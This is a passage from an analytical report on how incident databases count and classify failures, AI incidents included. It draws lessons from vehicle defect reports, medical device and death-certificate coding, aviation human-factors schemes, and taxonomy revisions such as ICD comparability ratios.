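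A second tier can also cause regulators to overlook serious incidents. Companies would tend to put doubtful cases in the lower tier, where they have less to explain, so a regulator would have to recheck a sample of the brief reports.

### One incident or thousands

Once an event qualifies, someone has to decide whether to count it as one incident or several. The Hugging Face breach was one break-in, but it involved about 700 agents, according to Mission Local, and more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. Anthropic's visa applications could be counted as one fault, two episodes or 20 submissions. The Commission's question about how many incidents there were has no definite answer until the Commission specifies which of these units the companies should count.

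The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is even harder to count. The AI Incident Database has a single record covering all the wrongly accused families. Paeth and colleagues explain that it isn't clear when the faulty algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since some families lost their children to foster care. A record for each family would represent the victims better, but the records would all describe the same faulty system, and outsiders know little about most individual cases.

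AIID's variants are a compromise between recording a repeated failure once and recording it thousands of times. McGregor and colleagues introduced them mainly to save labour, because editors can't investigate and classify every repetition. Their example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. By 2022 AIID had received at least nine reports about these systems, but its editors were waiting for a known misidentification before creating an incident. Any later misidentification by the same system would be a variant of the first, so the incident count would go from zero to one and stay there, however many people the system misidentified.

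The two ways of counting can give very different results. In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency's software wrongly accuses 100 families in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The agency then fixes it, but in 2027 twenty other agencies each install a different faulty system that wrongly accuses 10 families.

| Counting rule | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record per family | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
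| One record per system, with repeats as variants | 1 | 0 | 20 |

In 2026 the number of victims rises tenfold, while the number of new incidents falls to zero. In 2027 the number of victims falls by 80 per cent, but the failure has spread to 20 places, which only the second row shows. Someone deciding on compensation needs the number of victims, while someone deciding whether to regulate this kind of software needs the number of new incidents.

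Splitting one affair into many records can also skew a database's totals. If the database receives 500 other incidents in 2026, separate records for the 1,000 families would make up two-thirds of that year's total, and in a chart most AI failures would appear to concern welfare benefits. A single record for the whole affair would make up about 0.2 per cent.

Publishing separate counts of incidents and variants would solve much of this. McGregor and colleagues proposed identifiers that make it possible, with one number for the incident and another for the variant, so that the third variant of incident 101 would be 101.3. This works only if someone records the variants. A chatbot with millions of users can repeat a failure thousands of times without anyone writing it down, so even a careful count of variants will usually be too low.

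The rule also depends on what counts as the same system. That was fairly clear for one agency's software, but AI companies replace their models every few months. If each new version counts as a new system, a fault that survives four updates will produce five incidents. If all versions count as one system, the same fault will produce one incident, and a fault that a company fixed and later reintroduced will look as if it was never fixed. Databases could avoid the ambiguity by recording the product and the version separately.

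Journalists make some of these decisions before an editor sees the case. Paeth and colleagues write that news stories often merge the many separate acts in a Russian disinformation campaign into one narrative, without the details an editor would need to separate them. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, got its own AIID record because there was enough reporting on it alone. Other fakes from similar campaigns may appear only in a record about the whole campaign.

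Merging or splitting incidents can determine whether they cross a reporting threshold. Suppose a faulty system costs 10,000 people 200 euros each. No single loss is serious harm to property, but the total of 2 million euros might be. Perset and Aranda wrote "series of events" into the OECD's definition partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one. The EU definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote refers only to "an incident or malfunctioning", so a provider that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that it had 10,000 minor incidents rather than one serious one.

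## Cases from cars, medicine and aviation

AI incident databases are too young for anyone to know which recurring failures they have missed. Some older reporting systems have run long enough for investigators to establish what was actually going wrong and then check how people had coded the early reports.

The cases that come to light this way are a biased sample. They leave out defects that an analyst noticed in the codes within a month, because nobody commissions an audit of those, and patterns that nobody ever found. The cases can therefore show how miscoding helps to hide a failure and what else has to go wrong, but not how often this happens.

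### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) started recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, sometimes because the driver's knee had bumped the key ring. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the air bags would not inflate in a crash. GM recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the US, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

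The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, had been receiving reports of the defect since 2003. The best account of how it handled them is *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit of the agency's defects office by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

Manufacturers had to send NHTSA data every quarter under 24 vehicle codes, although an average car has over 15,000 components. Contractors coded consumer complaints under a separate, more detailed scheme. The auditors give the codes for five documents about the defect:

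| Received | Document | What it described | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | Complaint from a Saturn Ion driver | Engine shut off three times when a knee hit the keys | "Unknown or Other" and "Exterior Lighting: Headlights: Switch" |
| March 2005 | Report from a GM employee | Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder | "Engine and Engine Cooling" |
| February 2007 | GM bulletin to dealers | Key turning by accident, with loss of electrical systems | "Steering" |
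| May 2007 | Report from a GM employee | Pontiac Solstice turned off when a knee hit the key ring | "Electrical" |
| June 2007 | GM's file on a fatal Cobalt crash | Switch in the "accessory" position, air bags not inflated | None of the listed systems |

The headlight code is plainly a mistake, because the complaints scheme had a code for ignition switches. "Engine" and "Electrical" are both defensible, because the engine did stop, the switch is electrical, and the manufacturers' 24 codes included none for the ignition. When manufacturers asked how to apply the codes, NHTSA's analysts let each company decide.

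NHTSA staff told the auditors that certain manufacturers deliberately miscoded reports, writing "strange odor" instead of "fire" to keep them out of the fire category. Consumers, who chose from a separate list of 18 undefined categories, also made errors. The employee who screened their complaints estimated that 50 to 75 per cent named the wrong part.

Five documents are a tiny sample of the roughly 15,600 field reports and 9,266 complaints that NHTSA received about these cars. The auditors don't say how the rest were coded, so nobody can calculate how many cases a search on the best code would have missed. The clearest consequence of inconsistent coding was that the heads of NHTSA's investigation divisions found the manufacturers' counts of little use.

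The codes did reveal half the pattern. In March 2007 an analyst flagged a trend of air bags failing to inflate in Cobalts, and in September a colleague proposed an investigation, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths in Cobalts and Ions. A panel turned the proposal down in November without recording why. Staff later explained that the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars leaving the road. The employee assigned to monitor the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.

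NHTSA had not connected the air bags to the stalling, although a Wisconsin state trooper had done so in February 2007 while investigating the fatal crash in the table's last row. The trooper searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalts switching off while moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. The trooper had therefore worked out the defect from free text seven years before the recall. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file containing the trooper's report, and neither noted this finding. NHTSA's crash investigators raised the same possibility in an April 2007 report that the defects office says it never reviewed.

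Better coding would probably not have been enough. If every report had carried the right code, the stalling cars would have been under "ignition" and most of the crashes under "air bags", because after a crash a driver knows only that the air bags didn't inflate. To connect the two, someone would still have had to know that turning the ignition switch off disables the air bags, and NHTSA officials told the auditors that they hadn't understood this danger. Three of the employees who screened air bag reports had no training in air bags. An accurate count of cars stalling at speed might have prompted a recall on its own, but NHTSA already had detailed letters about these stalls and did not act.

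Several other failures weren't caused by categories. One person at NHTSA screened about 330 complaints a day and set aside roughly 90 per cent of them. In 2012 GM began sending documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's software couldn't read. GM had also used the air bag code, a reasonable label, for 13 reports that may have involved the ignition switch, and NHTSA staff read only one of them before the recall.

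Only one of the auditors' 17 recommendations mentions how manufacturers assign codes, while 11 concern how NHTSA's staff analyse reports and choose what to investigate. NHTSA replied that it had begun looking for links between a symptom in one vehicle system and a failure in another. It also pointed out that its defect investigations had led to 1,889 recalls over the previous decade. Codes may have helped to start many of those recalls, but the audit didn't trace their origins.

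### Deaths filed as injuries and malfunctions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Whoever files a report classifies the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other". The rules require "death" whenever the device might have contributed to a patient's death or the cause of death is unknown. According to *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, FDA staff review every report labelled as a death but can't review most of the others, so a death filed under another label may go unreviewed.

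Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, searched the text of reports filed between 1991 and April 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired":

1. The search found 290,141 reports of a serious injury or death.
2. Reporters had labelled 151,145 of these as deaths, which left 138,996 under other labels or none.
3. After reading a sample of reports with other labels, the researchers estimated that 23 per cent of the 138,996, or about 31,552, described a death.
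4. Adding the two groups gives about 182,700 reports of deaths, of which 17 per cent had another label.

The 23 per cent is a share of the reports not labelled as deaths, but people often quote it as a share of all deaths. ICIJ does so, as does *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, which uses it to argue that device deaths are undercounted.

The share can be higher for a single product. Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter* describes an earlier research letter on the MitraClip, a device for repairing heart valves. Reporters had filed 97 of 392 patient deaths (24.7 per cent) as injuries or malfunctions. A doctor who counted only the reports labelled "death" would have found 295.

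An FDA spokesperson objected that a report can contain the word "death" without the event counting as a death in the database, and that many of the reports concerned devices for patients already at high risk of dying. The objection is fair for patients whom the device clearly didn't harm, so 17 per cent may be too high. But the FDA's rule is to classify doubtful cases as deaths, and the death of a seriously ill patient with an implanted device is often a doubtful case.

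Better categories would help more with this problem than with the one at NHTSA. The "death" label combines a fact, whether the patient died, with a judgement, whether the device might have contributed. Asking about each separately would let the FDA find every death and debate the causes afterwards. The extra reading looks manageable, since 31,552 reports over 28 years is about 1,100 a year, although recent years would have more.

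Lalani and colleagues show that deaths stayed under other labels for up to three decades, until someone searched the text of the reports. They don't show that any dangerous device stayed on sale longer as a result. Late reporting may matter as much, and better labels can't fix it. The BMJ Group describes an analysis of recent data that found manufacturers had sent the FDA over 400,000 device reports more than six months after learning of the event.

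### AI devices in the same database

The FDA also uses MAUDE for AI-enabled devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 such devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Reporters labelled 91 per cent of the events as malfunctions, compared with 77 per cent for other devices. Only two were labelled "death". Both concerned users of a blood glucose monitor, and neither report connected the death to the device, so these mistakes were the opposite of those Lalani and colleagues found.

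The label "injury" can be misleading too. In one case, a patient whose heart analysis came back negative later had serious chest pain and needed urgent catheterization. The company investigated and blamed a human analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues found many reports like this, in which the device was coded as faulty but a person had made the mistake. MAUDE doesn't track how often that happens.

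Some failures of AI devices can't appear in the database because they aren't individual events. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong about the group, but no single result is a malfunction, since an 80 per cent chance allows for the patient being healthy. The same is true when a model is less accurate for one ethnic group, or becomes less accurate as the mix of patients changes. A hospital would notice these failures only by comparing many results with the patients' later diagnoses.

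Babic and colleagues therefore suggest quarterly reports from manufacturers on changes to training data and to the conditions in which people use a device. This seems a better remedy than a new label for individual events, though finer labels would still help with the failures that hospitals do report. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used device-problem codes with 27 top-level categories. Only one of these, A11, covers software, including AI, so an app that crashes and a model that misreads scans get the same top-level code.

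Hospitals could also record more when they investigate. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes fields for the model's version and settings, how staff used the tool as opposed to its approved use, and whether existing monitoring should have caught the problem. If the version is recorded, a later investigator could regroup old cases by model without relying on the original coder's view of the cause.

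This work shows where the FDA's categories could hide a dangerous pattern, but it doesn't identify one that they are known to have hidden. Report counts would also be a poor guide to where to look, since fewer than five devices account for over 98 per cent of reports. One heartbeat-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

### Overdose deaths with no drug named

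American death certificates are supposed to list the drugs involved in a fatal overdose. Almost a quarter of them name none, and the official coders then have to use a code for unspecified drugs. Ruhm (2016), in *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012*, estimated what the counts would have been if every certificate had named at least one drug:

1. He calculated, for each county and year, the share of overdose certificates that named a drug.
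2. He fitted a statistical model of how the chance that a certificate mentioned a given drug depended on that share, and on the person's age, sex, race, education, marital status and region, and the weekday of death.
3. He set the share to 100 per cent for every county and used the model to predict how often certificates would have mentioned the drug.
4. He multiplied the result by the total number of overdose deaths.

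Death certificates recorded 16,007 deaths involving opioid painkillers in 2012, or 38.6 per cent of all overdose deaths. The corrected figures were 22,534 deaths and 54.3 per cent.

The gaps distorted comparisons between places even more. In the ten states that named drugs least often, 24.7 per cent of death certificates for overdoses in 2012 mentioned an opioid painkiller, compared with 52.1 per cent in the eleven states that named drugs most often. The two groups had similar overall overdose death rates, at 14.1 and 13.4 per 100,000 people, so the recorded rates for painkillers work out at about 3.5 and 7.0. An official who compared those rates would have concluded that deaths from opioid painkillers were half as common in the first group. Some of that difference may be real, but much of it probably reflects how certifiers filled in death certificates.

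The epidemic's upward trend was visible throughout, despite the incomplete certificates. Recorded deaths involving opioid painkillers rose from 4,030 in 1999 to 16,007 in 2012. The share of certificates naming a drug was 78 per cent in 1999, 73 per cent in 2008 and 76 per cent in 2012, so the undercount was fairly steady.

Ruhm's correction assumes that counties that rarely name drugs are similar to those that usually do, after adjusting for measured differences. According to *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose*, Buchanich and colleagues used a simpler method with a comparable assumption, that opioids were as common among unspecified accidental overdoses as among specified ones. They estimated that the counts for 1999 to 2015 could have missed about 70,000 opioid deaths. Ruhm's corrected rate for all opioids in 2015 was 21 per cent above the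 reported rate.

New categories could not have shown which drug caused these deaths, because the death certificates did not name it. The certificates also lacked the longer descriptions that researchers can search in the FDA's device reports. Statistical methods could correct the totals, but identifying the drug that killed a particular person would require toxicology results, if anyone had ordered the tests.

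The categories themselves caused a separate problem. *What Your Death Certificate Says About You May Be Wrong* (Peppin, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) explains that opium, heroin and methadone have their own codes, while nearly all other named opioids share two. Deaths from illegally made fentanyl can therefore fall under the same code as deaths from prescription drugs. Even if a certifier named the drug correctly, a health department could not tell from a count by code whether to concentrate on doctors or on drug dealers.

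### Thousands of terms for side effects

Drug regulators worry that their categories are too narrow. They code suspected side effects with MedDRA, a medical dictionary of over 80,000 terms. A coder turns a patient's words, such as "L hip pain" or "painful right hip", into a standard "preferred term", in this case "Pain in hip". Version 24.0 had more than 24,000 preferred terms, and several can describe nearly the same condition.

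Regulators look for drugs with an unusual number of reports of one reaction. *A case report: using SNOMED CT for grouping Adverse Drug Reactions Terms* describes a conflict between accurate coding, which needs many specific terms, and detection, which needs similar conditions to be counted together. If the terms are numerous but poorly connected, reports are scattered across them, with few under each, and a new side effect is harder to detect.

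MedDRA's broader levels don't reliably fix this. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* gives the example of abdominal pain. One broader heading includes most of the relevant terms, but also pain in the oesophagus. "Abdominal discomfort" is under another heading, along with hiccups. Some reactions, such as anaphylactic shock, affect several organs, but each of MedDRA's broader headings belongs to a single organ system or similar class.

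Specialists have therefore built lists of terms that cut across the hierarchy. MedDRA includes a set called Standardised MedDRA Queries, and *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* describes another that the FDA made for reviewing clinical trials, where a careless evaluation can miss important signals. These lists don't change the original codes, so analysts can regroup old reports without recoding them. But someone has to choose the terms before running the search, as *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* points out, so the lists work best for reactions that somebody already suspects.

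It is plausible that fine-grained terms have delayed the discovery of some side effects, and regulators' work on grouping terms suggests that they take the risk seriously. But this research is based on the structure of the dictionary, and it includes no measurement of a delay and no example of a side effect that regulators found late for this reason. MedDRA is therefore better evidence for grouping as a remedy than for the delays themselves.

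### Coding human error

Aviation investigators often disagree about how to code an accident's causes, even when they have a full account of it. Many use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has 19 categories on four levels, from a pilot's unsafe act to the influence of the organisation. The US Department of Defense's version adds 147 narrower subcodes.

Researchers disagree about whether people can apply HFACS consistently. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen and the scheme's developers, Wiegmann and Shappell, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied in a letter to the journal that only six of the papers had specifically tested agreement between coders, and that five of those six had found HFACS unreliable.

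Part of the dispute is about what to measure. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips had 22 military officers code the same incident with the Defense Department's version of the system. The overall kappa was 0.75, but much of the agreement was that particular factors had not contributed. Two coders who each chose 5 of the 147 subcodes, with none in common, would still agree on 93 per cent of them.

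In his reply to Burnham, Shappell argued that the subcodes are local additions and not part of HFACS, and that some of the poor results came from untrained coders or from asking people to identify causes before classifying them. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) avoided both problems in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. They recruited 125 safety professionals from HFACS training workshops. These coders classified 95 causes already extracted from real accidents, five for each category, and their agreement was acceptable.

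That result is useful, but it came from a list of causes selected to fit the scheme, whereas an investigator starts with an accident and has the harder job of identifying its causes. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011) came closer to everyday practice by using 14 reports from military air traffic control. Consensus was low among both air traffic controllers and human factors specialists. The tests on AI incidents showed the same contrast, with higher agreement when coders worked from a summary of what had happened.

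Redesigning a classification scheme can make it more reliable. Olsen (2016) proposed improvements to such schemes and tested them on the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS, where they raised reliability by more than 20 per cent at every level. Burnham writes that the US Air Force instead stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the Defense Department's version of HFACS was unreliable. Shappell thought it would have been wiser to cut the number of subcodes. He was probably right, since the broader categories had done better in tests and recurring problems are likely to show up first in minor accidents.

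Ross, Wallace and Davies (2004) argue in *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability* that a coding scheme is only as useful as the consensus its users can reach. On this view, if investigators can't agree on which accidents involved "poor supervision", a chart of poor supervision by year can't support any conclusion. In *Beyond Human Error*, Wallace and Ross (2006) draw on research in the rail, nuclear and defence industries to argue that safety scientists who concentrate on human error often ignore the wider system. An investigator could then apply the categories consistently and still overlook why accidents recur.

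The first argument is right about fine distinctions but too strong as a general rule. Coders who confuse two subcodes of one category can still produce a sound count of the category, and a ranking of common causes can be correct despite many individual mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to publish counts only at the level of detail where tests have shown that coders agree. Few organisations could do this today, because few run the tests. *The intercoder agreement when using the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method* (2010) had seven coders classify four road accidents, and notes that researchers rarely check agreement on road-accident schemes either.

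None of these studies shows that unreliable HFACS codes hid a particular hazard. To show that, someone would have to do an aviation equivalent of the NHTSA audit, starting from a known cause of accidents and looking up how investigators had coded it.

### Keeping the story beside the code

The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential reports from pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others. It keeps each reporter's own narrative alongside the codes its analysts assign, so a later reader can look for causes that had no code at the time. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, count over a million reports and recommend the system as a model for AI incidents. They distinguish an incident's observable features from its underlying factors, and argue that coding the observable features carefully makes it easier to work out the causes later.

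They give no example of a hazard that someone found this way. Cars and medical devices provide better evidence for keeping narratives, because the text in those cases contained what the codes had left out. The Wisconsin trooper only had to search NHTSA's complaints, and Lalani and colleagues only needed a list of phrases that mean a patient has died.

Narratives help only if they include the relevant details. Another complaint to NHTSA, from June 2005, stated that an accident had destroyed a Cobalt and injured someone, and that the air bags hadn't inflated. It didn't mention whether the impact was to the front, side or back, so nobody could tell whether the air bags should have inflated. Some manufacturers' field reports included a technician's analysis of the cause, while others were only a few lines long. Volume is also a problem. MAUDE had 11.8 million reports by the time ICIJ wrote about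 it, far more than the FDA's staff could read, although language models now make it much easier to search them.

Turri and Dzombak warned that AI failures tend to be specific to one system and setting, unlike a faulty physical part that many vehicles share. This was more convincing in 2022 than it is now. Many companies now build products on the same few models, so one model's fault can turn up in all of them, as GM's faulty switch did in Cobalts, Ions and Solstices. The trooper could find the other Cobalts because NHTSA's complaints list the car's make, model and year. News stories about AI incidents seldom name the underlying model, so someone who suspected a fault in one would find it much harder to search for similar incidents.

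## How vocabularies change and how counts stay comparable

Suppose an AI incident database records 40 cases in a category one year and 75 the next. Readers can't tell from the totals alone whether the failure became much more common or whether the rise came from taxonomy drift, which is change over time in what a category covers.

At least four changes can produce such a rise:

| What changed | How the count rises | How to check |
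|---|---|---|
| The systems | New systems fail in ways that older software couldn't | Read the new cases and compare them with the old ones |
| The coders | A new volunteer or language model applies the same definition more generously | Have the new coder relabel old records |
| The definition | An editor widens the category | Label the same records under both definitions |
| The coverage of old records | Coders apply a new label only to new incidents | Search the text of old records for cases that should have it |

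These changes tend to happen together. When a new kind of system starts to fail, editors revise the definitions to fit it, coders get new instructions, and nobody has time to go back over the old records. Counts from the years before and after then differ in all four respects.

New kinds of AI systems can make a trend misleading even if every label is correct. A category for lack of robustness could include a car that failed to see a pedestrian in 2018 and a chatbot that invented a court case in 2025. The category's total wouldn't show whether either kind of failure had become more common.

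### Yearly changes to medical headings

MeSH, the vocabulary that MEDLINE indexers use, changes every year. The 2018 revision added 474 main headings, replaced 106 with more up-to-date terms and deleted 7, according to infoDOCKET's *What's New for 2018 MeSH (Medical Subject Headings)* (2017). The added headings made up less than 2 per cent of the resulting 28,939.

Each autumn the National Library of Medicine also updates the headings on existing records to match the coming year's version. This keeps counts comparable when a heading is renamed, because old and new records have the same label. In 2026, for example, "Carcinoma, Basal Cell" became "Basal Cell Carcinoma" (National Library of Medicine, 2026).

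Merging headings loses information. The same revision deleted "Dietary Patterns" and sent users to "Diet". Once old articles have moved to the broader heading, anyone counting the narrower topic needs an older copy of the data. The National Library of Medicine's *Annual MEDLINE®/PubMed® Year-End Processing Activities (YEP)* also lists deleted headings that became synonyms for new ones that don't mean the same thing. Replacing those labels automatically would put articles under headings that no indexer had chosen for them.

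The library doesn't usually apply new headings to old articles, because someone would have to reread them. A search on a new heading therefore finds mostly recent work, even if people have studied the subject for decades.

Changes to publication-type labels can distort a chart of counts over time. *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2026) announced a new type, "Evidence Synthesis", and the discontinuation of "Seminal Article". If the library follows its usual practice of leaving the labels on existing records unchanged, a chart would show evidence syntheses suddenly appearing in 2026 and seminal articles dying out, because indexers would apply only the new label to new records.

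The library's indexing software also went on assigning some 2025 terms for two to three months after the 2026 revision, while engineers retrained it. The library announced this in advance and planned to update the affected records afterwards. If an AI incident database changed the model or prompt it uses to label incidents without recording the change, nobody could find and correct the affected labels.

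The National Library of Medicine publishes a crosswalk, a table that maps the terms of one version to those of another. Its *MeSH 2025 Update* (2025) lists replaced terms, including those from 2023 and 2024. A crosswalk can handle renamed and merged categories, but not a category that has split in two, since the table can't show which old articles belong in which half. The MSK Library advises users to check their saved searches after each revision, because a search that relies on a removed term may find nothing. A slight shift in a heading's meaning is harder to notice than an empty result, because the search still returns plausible articles.

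### Coding the same deaths twice

Medical headings show that a large institution can revise a vocabulary every year, but the best evidence on how much a revision changes the counts comes from death certificates. Countries code causes of death with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has been revised about every ten years since 1900. The US switched from the ninth version to the tenth, ICD-10, for deaths from 1999 onwards. The number of categories rose from about 5,000 to about 8,000, and some rules for choosing the underlying cause of death changed.

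To measure the effect, government statisticians used double coding, which means labelling the same records under both versions. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, report the results for 1.85 million of the 2.31 million US deaths in 1996. For each cause, they calculated a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = cases under the new version / cases under the old version

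The same method would work for the AI incident database with 40 cases one year and 75 the next. Suppose its editors revised the definition between the two years. They label a sample of incidents under both versions and find 20 cases under the old rules and 30 under the new ones, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the first year's 40 cases by 1.5 gives 60, roughly the number that coders would have recorded under the new rules. On comparable figures, the failure increased by 25 per cent, from 60 cases to 75, rather than by the 88 per cent shown in the chart.

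A sample this small leaves the ratio very uncertain. If all 20 of the old cases are among the 30 new ones, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 1.9. The adjusted count for the first year could be from about 46 to 77, and the real change could range from a 60 per cent rise to a slight fall. With ten times as many cases, the interval would narrow to between 1.4 and 1.6, which is enough to show that the failure increased.

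Even 20 cases of a rare failure can be hard to find. If the failure makes up 1 per cent of incidents, coders would have to label about 2,000 incidents, more than the AI Incident Database holds.

With nearly two million deaths, Anderson and colleagues had little sampling error for common causes, and some of their ratios were far from 1:

| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis, while ICD-10 accepts any mention |
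| Septicemia | 1.19 | Coders now choose it over pneumonia when a certificate lists both |
| Cancer | 1.01 | Deaths moved in and out in nearly equal numbers |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | Coders more often treat pneumonia as the result of another illness |
| Chronic and unspecified bronchitis | 0.39 | Many cases moved to a new code for obstructive lung disease |

Without the ratios, a reader could have concluded that pneumonia deaths fell by nearly a third in 1999 and that an Alzheimer's epidemic had begun.

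A category can have a ratio near 1 even when some of its cases have changed. Cancer gained deaths that coders had previously attributed to pneumonia and lost others to HIV, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the total, but a researcher who wanted to study the same group of cases before and after the revision would have a partly different group. Such movement also makes a ratio less certain. If only 10 incidents in the small AI sample counted as cases under both versions, the interval around 1.5 would widen to between about 1.0 and 2.3.

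Ratios also go out of date. About 95 per cent of the extra Alzheimer's deaths came from an ICD-9 category called presenile dementia. Deaths in that category rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998, while deaths coded as Alzheimer's disease rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. Dividing the combined total by the Alzheimer's count gives a ratio of about 1.69 for 1998, and Anderson and colleagues thought it could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999. Anyone who applied the 1996 ratio to the 1998 figures would have underestimated the comparable total by about 3,000 deaths. AI incidents change faster than causes of death, so editors should double-code records from the last year before a revision rather than an old set that happens to be available.

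Some of the measured changes came from mistakes. An error in the coding software put some hepatitis and tuberculosis deaths in the wrong ICD-10 category, which made the comparability ratios for those diseases too low. A comparability ratio measures every difference between two rounds of coding, including differences unrelated to the new definitions.

Unusual deaths were the hardest to compare. The software rejected about 20 per cent of certificates, or more than 450,000 records, and people had coded only 13,703 of them by hand in time for the report. The rejected records included many maternal deaths, surgical complications and bad reactions to drugs, so Anderson and colleagues gave no ratios for those causes. An AI incident database that left difficult records out of its double coding would also lack ratios for some categories, probably the newest kinds of failure.

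A state that uses a ratio also needs to allow for chance in its own numbers. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* gives septicemia as an example. Applying the ratio of 1.19 raises the 1998 count from about 318 deaths to 379, close to the 376 actual deaths in 1999, so an apparent rise of about 18 per cent disappears. The department gives a range of 375.3 to 382.7 for the adjusted count, but this covers only uncertainty in the ratio. A yearly count of 376 deaths would vary by about 38 in either direction by chance alone, so a difference of ten or twenty deaths would have meant little even though it fell outside the range.

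### Library classes that changed meaning

The Dewey Decimal Classification numbers library books by subject, and the number determines where each book is shelved. Tennis (2012), in *The Strange Case of Eugenics*, traced how eugenics moved through the scheme's editions. It first appeared in 1911, mainly as a biological science, near genetics. Dewey's editors removed it from the sciences in the 1950s, and later editions put it under subjects such as social science and ethics. One of its original numbers, 575.6, now means the reproductive parts of plants.

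Libraries seldom relabel old books, because someone has to take each one off the shelf and put a new number on it. As a result, some libraries have early books on eugenics next to books on plant reproduction, both under 575.6. A program that counted the books under that number would combine two unrelated subjects without any sign of an error.

Eugenics is unusual because Dewey's editors try not to move subjects, partly to spare libraries the disruption. But Fox (2016), in *Subjects in Doubt*, found that the classification of intersex people had also changed, in 14 of 23 editions. The subject had its own class, lost it, got it back and lost it again.

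Tennis, in *Collocative Integrity and Our Many Varied Subjects*, measured how far cataloguers followed the scheme, using records from 665 libraries. He took books whose first subject heading was "eugenics" and checked whether their Dewey numbers were ones that the scheme offered for eugenics at the time. He did the same for anatomy, a much more stable subject:

| Subject | In a current class for the subject | In an outdated class | Elsewhere |
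|---|---|---|---|
| Eugenics | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| Anatomy | 59% | 9% | 32% |

Most of the books behind the poor result for eugenics were in classes that Dewey had never listed for the subject. Cataloguers' continued use of old numbers explains only 1 per cent of the books. Some of the choices outside Dewey's listed classes were probably reasonable, because a history of sterilisation laws can belong with law or history. The figures therefore show that books on eugenics were scattered, but not how much of the scattering came from revisions.

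The measure stopped working for a third subject, the Roma, whom the scheme called "Gypsies". From 1965, cataloguers using Dewey could build numbers for ethnic groups by combining codes from tables, so a correct number might not match any class on Tennis's list. A check on AI incident labels could fail in the same way if a scheme replaced fixed categories with combinations of facets.

### How AI incident schemes have changed

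AI incident schemes are only a few years old, but they have already changed in similar ways. CSET's first taxonomy for the AI Incident Database covered 100 incidents. Coders labeled 18 of them "Psychological harm", making it the second most common type after harm to social or political systems, which had 19. CSET's later framework had no such category, according to a comparison of harm taxonomies by Abercrombie and colleagues.

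The MIT tracker took its original harm categories from that later framework. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* page lists ten types of harm. The repository's current *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Psychological harm was therefore included, dropped and restored within a few years. Someone who compared the schemes by date without knowing that the categories had changed could conclude that AI had stopped causing psychological harm for a while.

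MIT's additions should change the other counts less than a new ICD category would. The tracker rates each incident on each of the 13 types of harm separately, so a new type doesn't take incidents away from the others. It also rates every incident in the database, so old cases get the new ratings too. The number of incidents with at least one severe harm could still rise sharply, because an incident can now qualify on psychological harm alone.

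CSET applied the second edition of its classification scheme to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then discontinued the work. Incidents since then have no CSET labels, so a chart of those labels by year would show every kind of harm falling to zero. The 100 incidents with first-edition labels would make a natural sample for double coding, but most are too old to include the kinds of generative AI failure that now dominate the news.

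The AI Incident Database's policy on admitting schemes dates from May 2025, eleven months after CSET stopped. The database prefers owners who will keep their schemes going, and it asks them to give each category a unique identifier and document how they developed it. These are sensible conditions, and identifiers could prevent a repeat of 575.6. But the policy doesn't cover what owners should do with existing labels when they revise a definition, and owners aren't asked to number their versions or double-code a sample.

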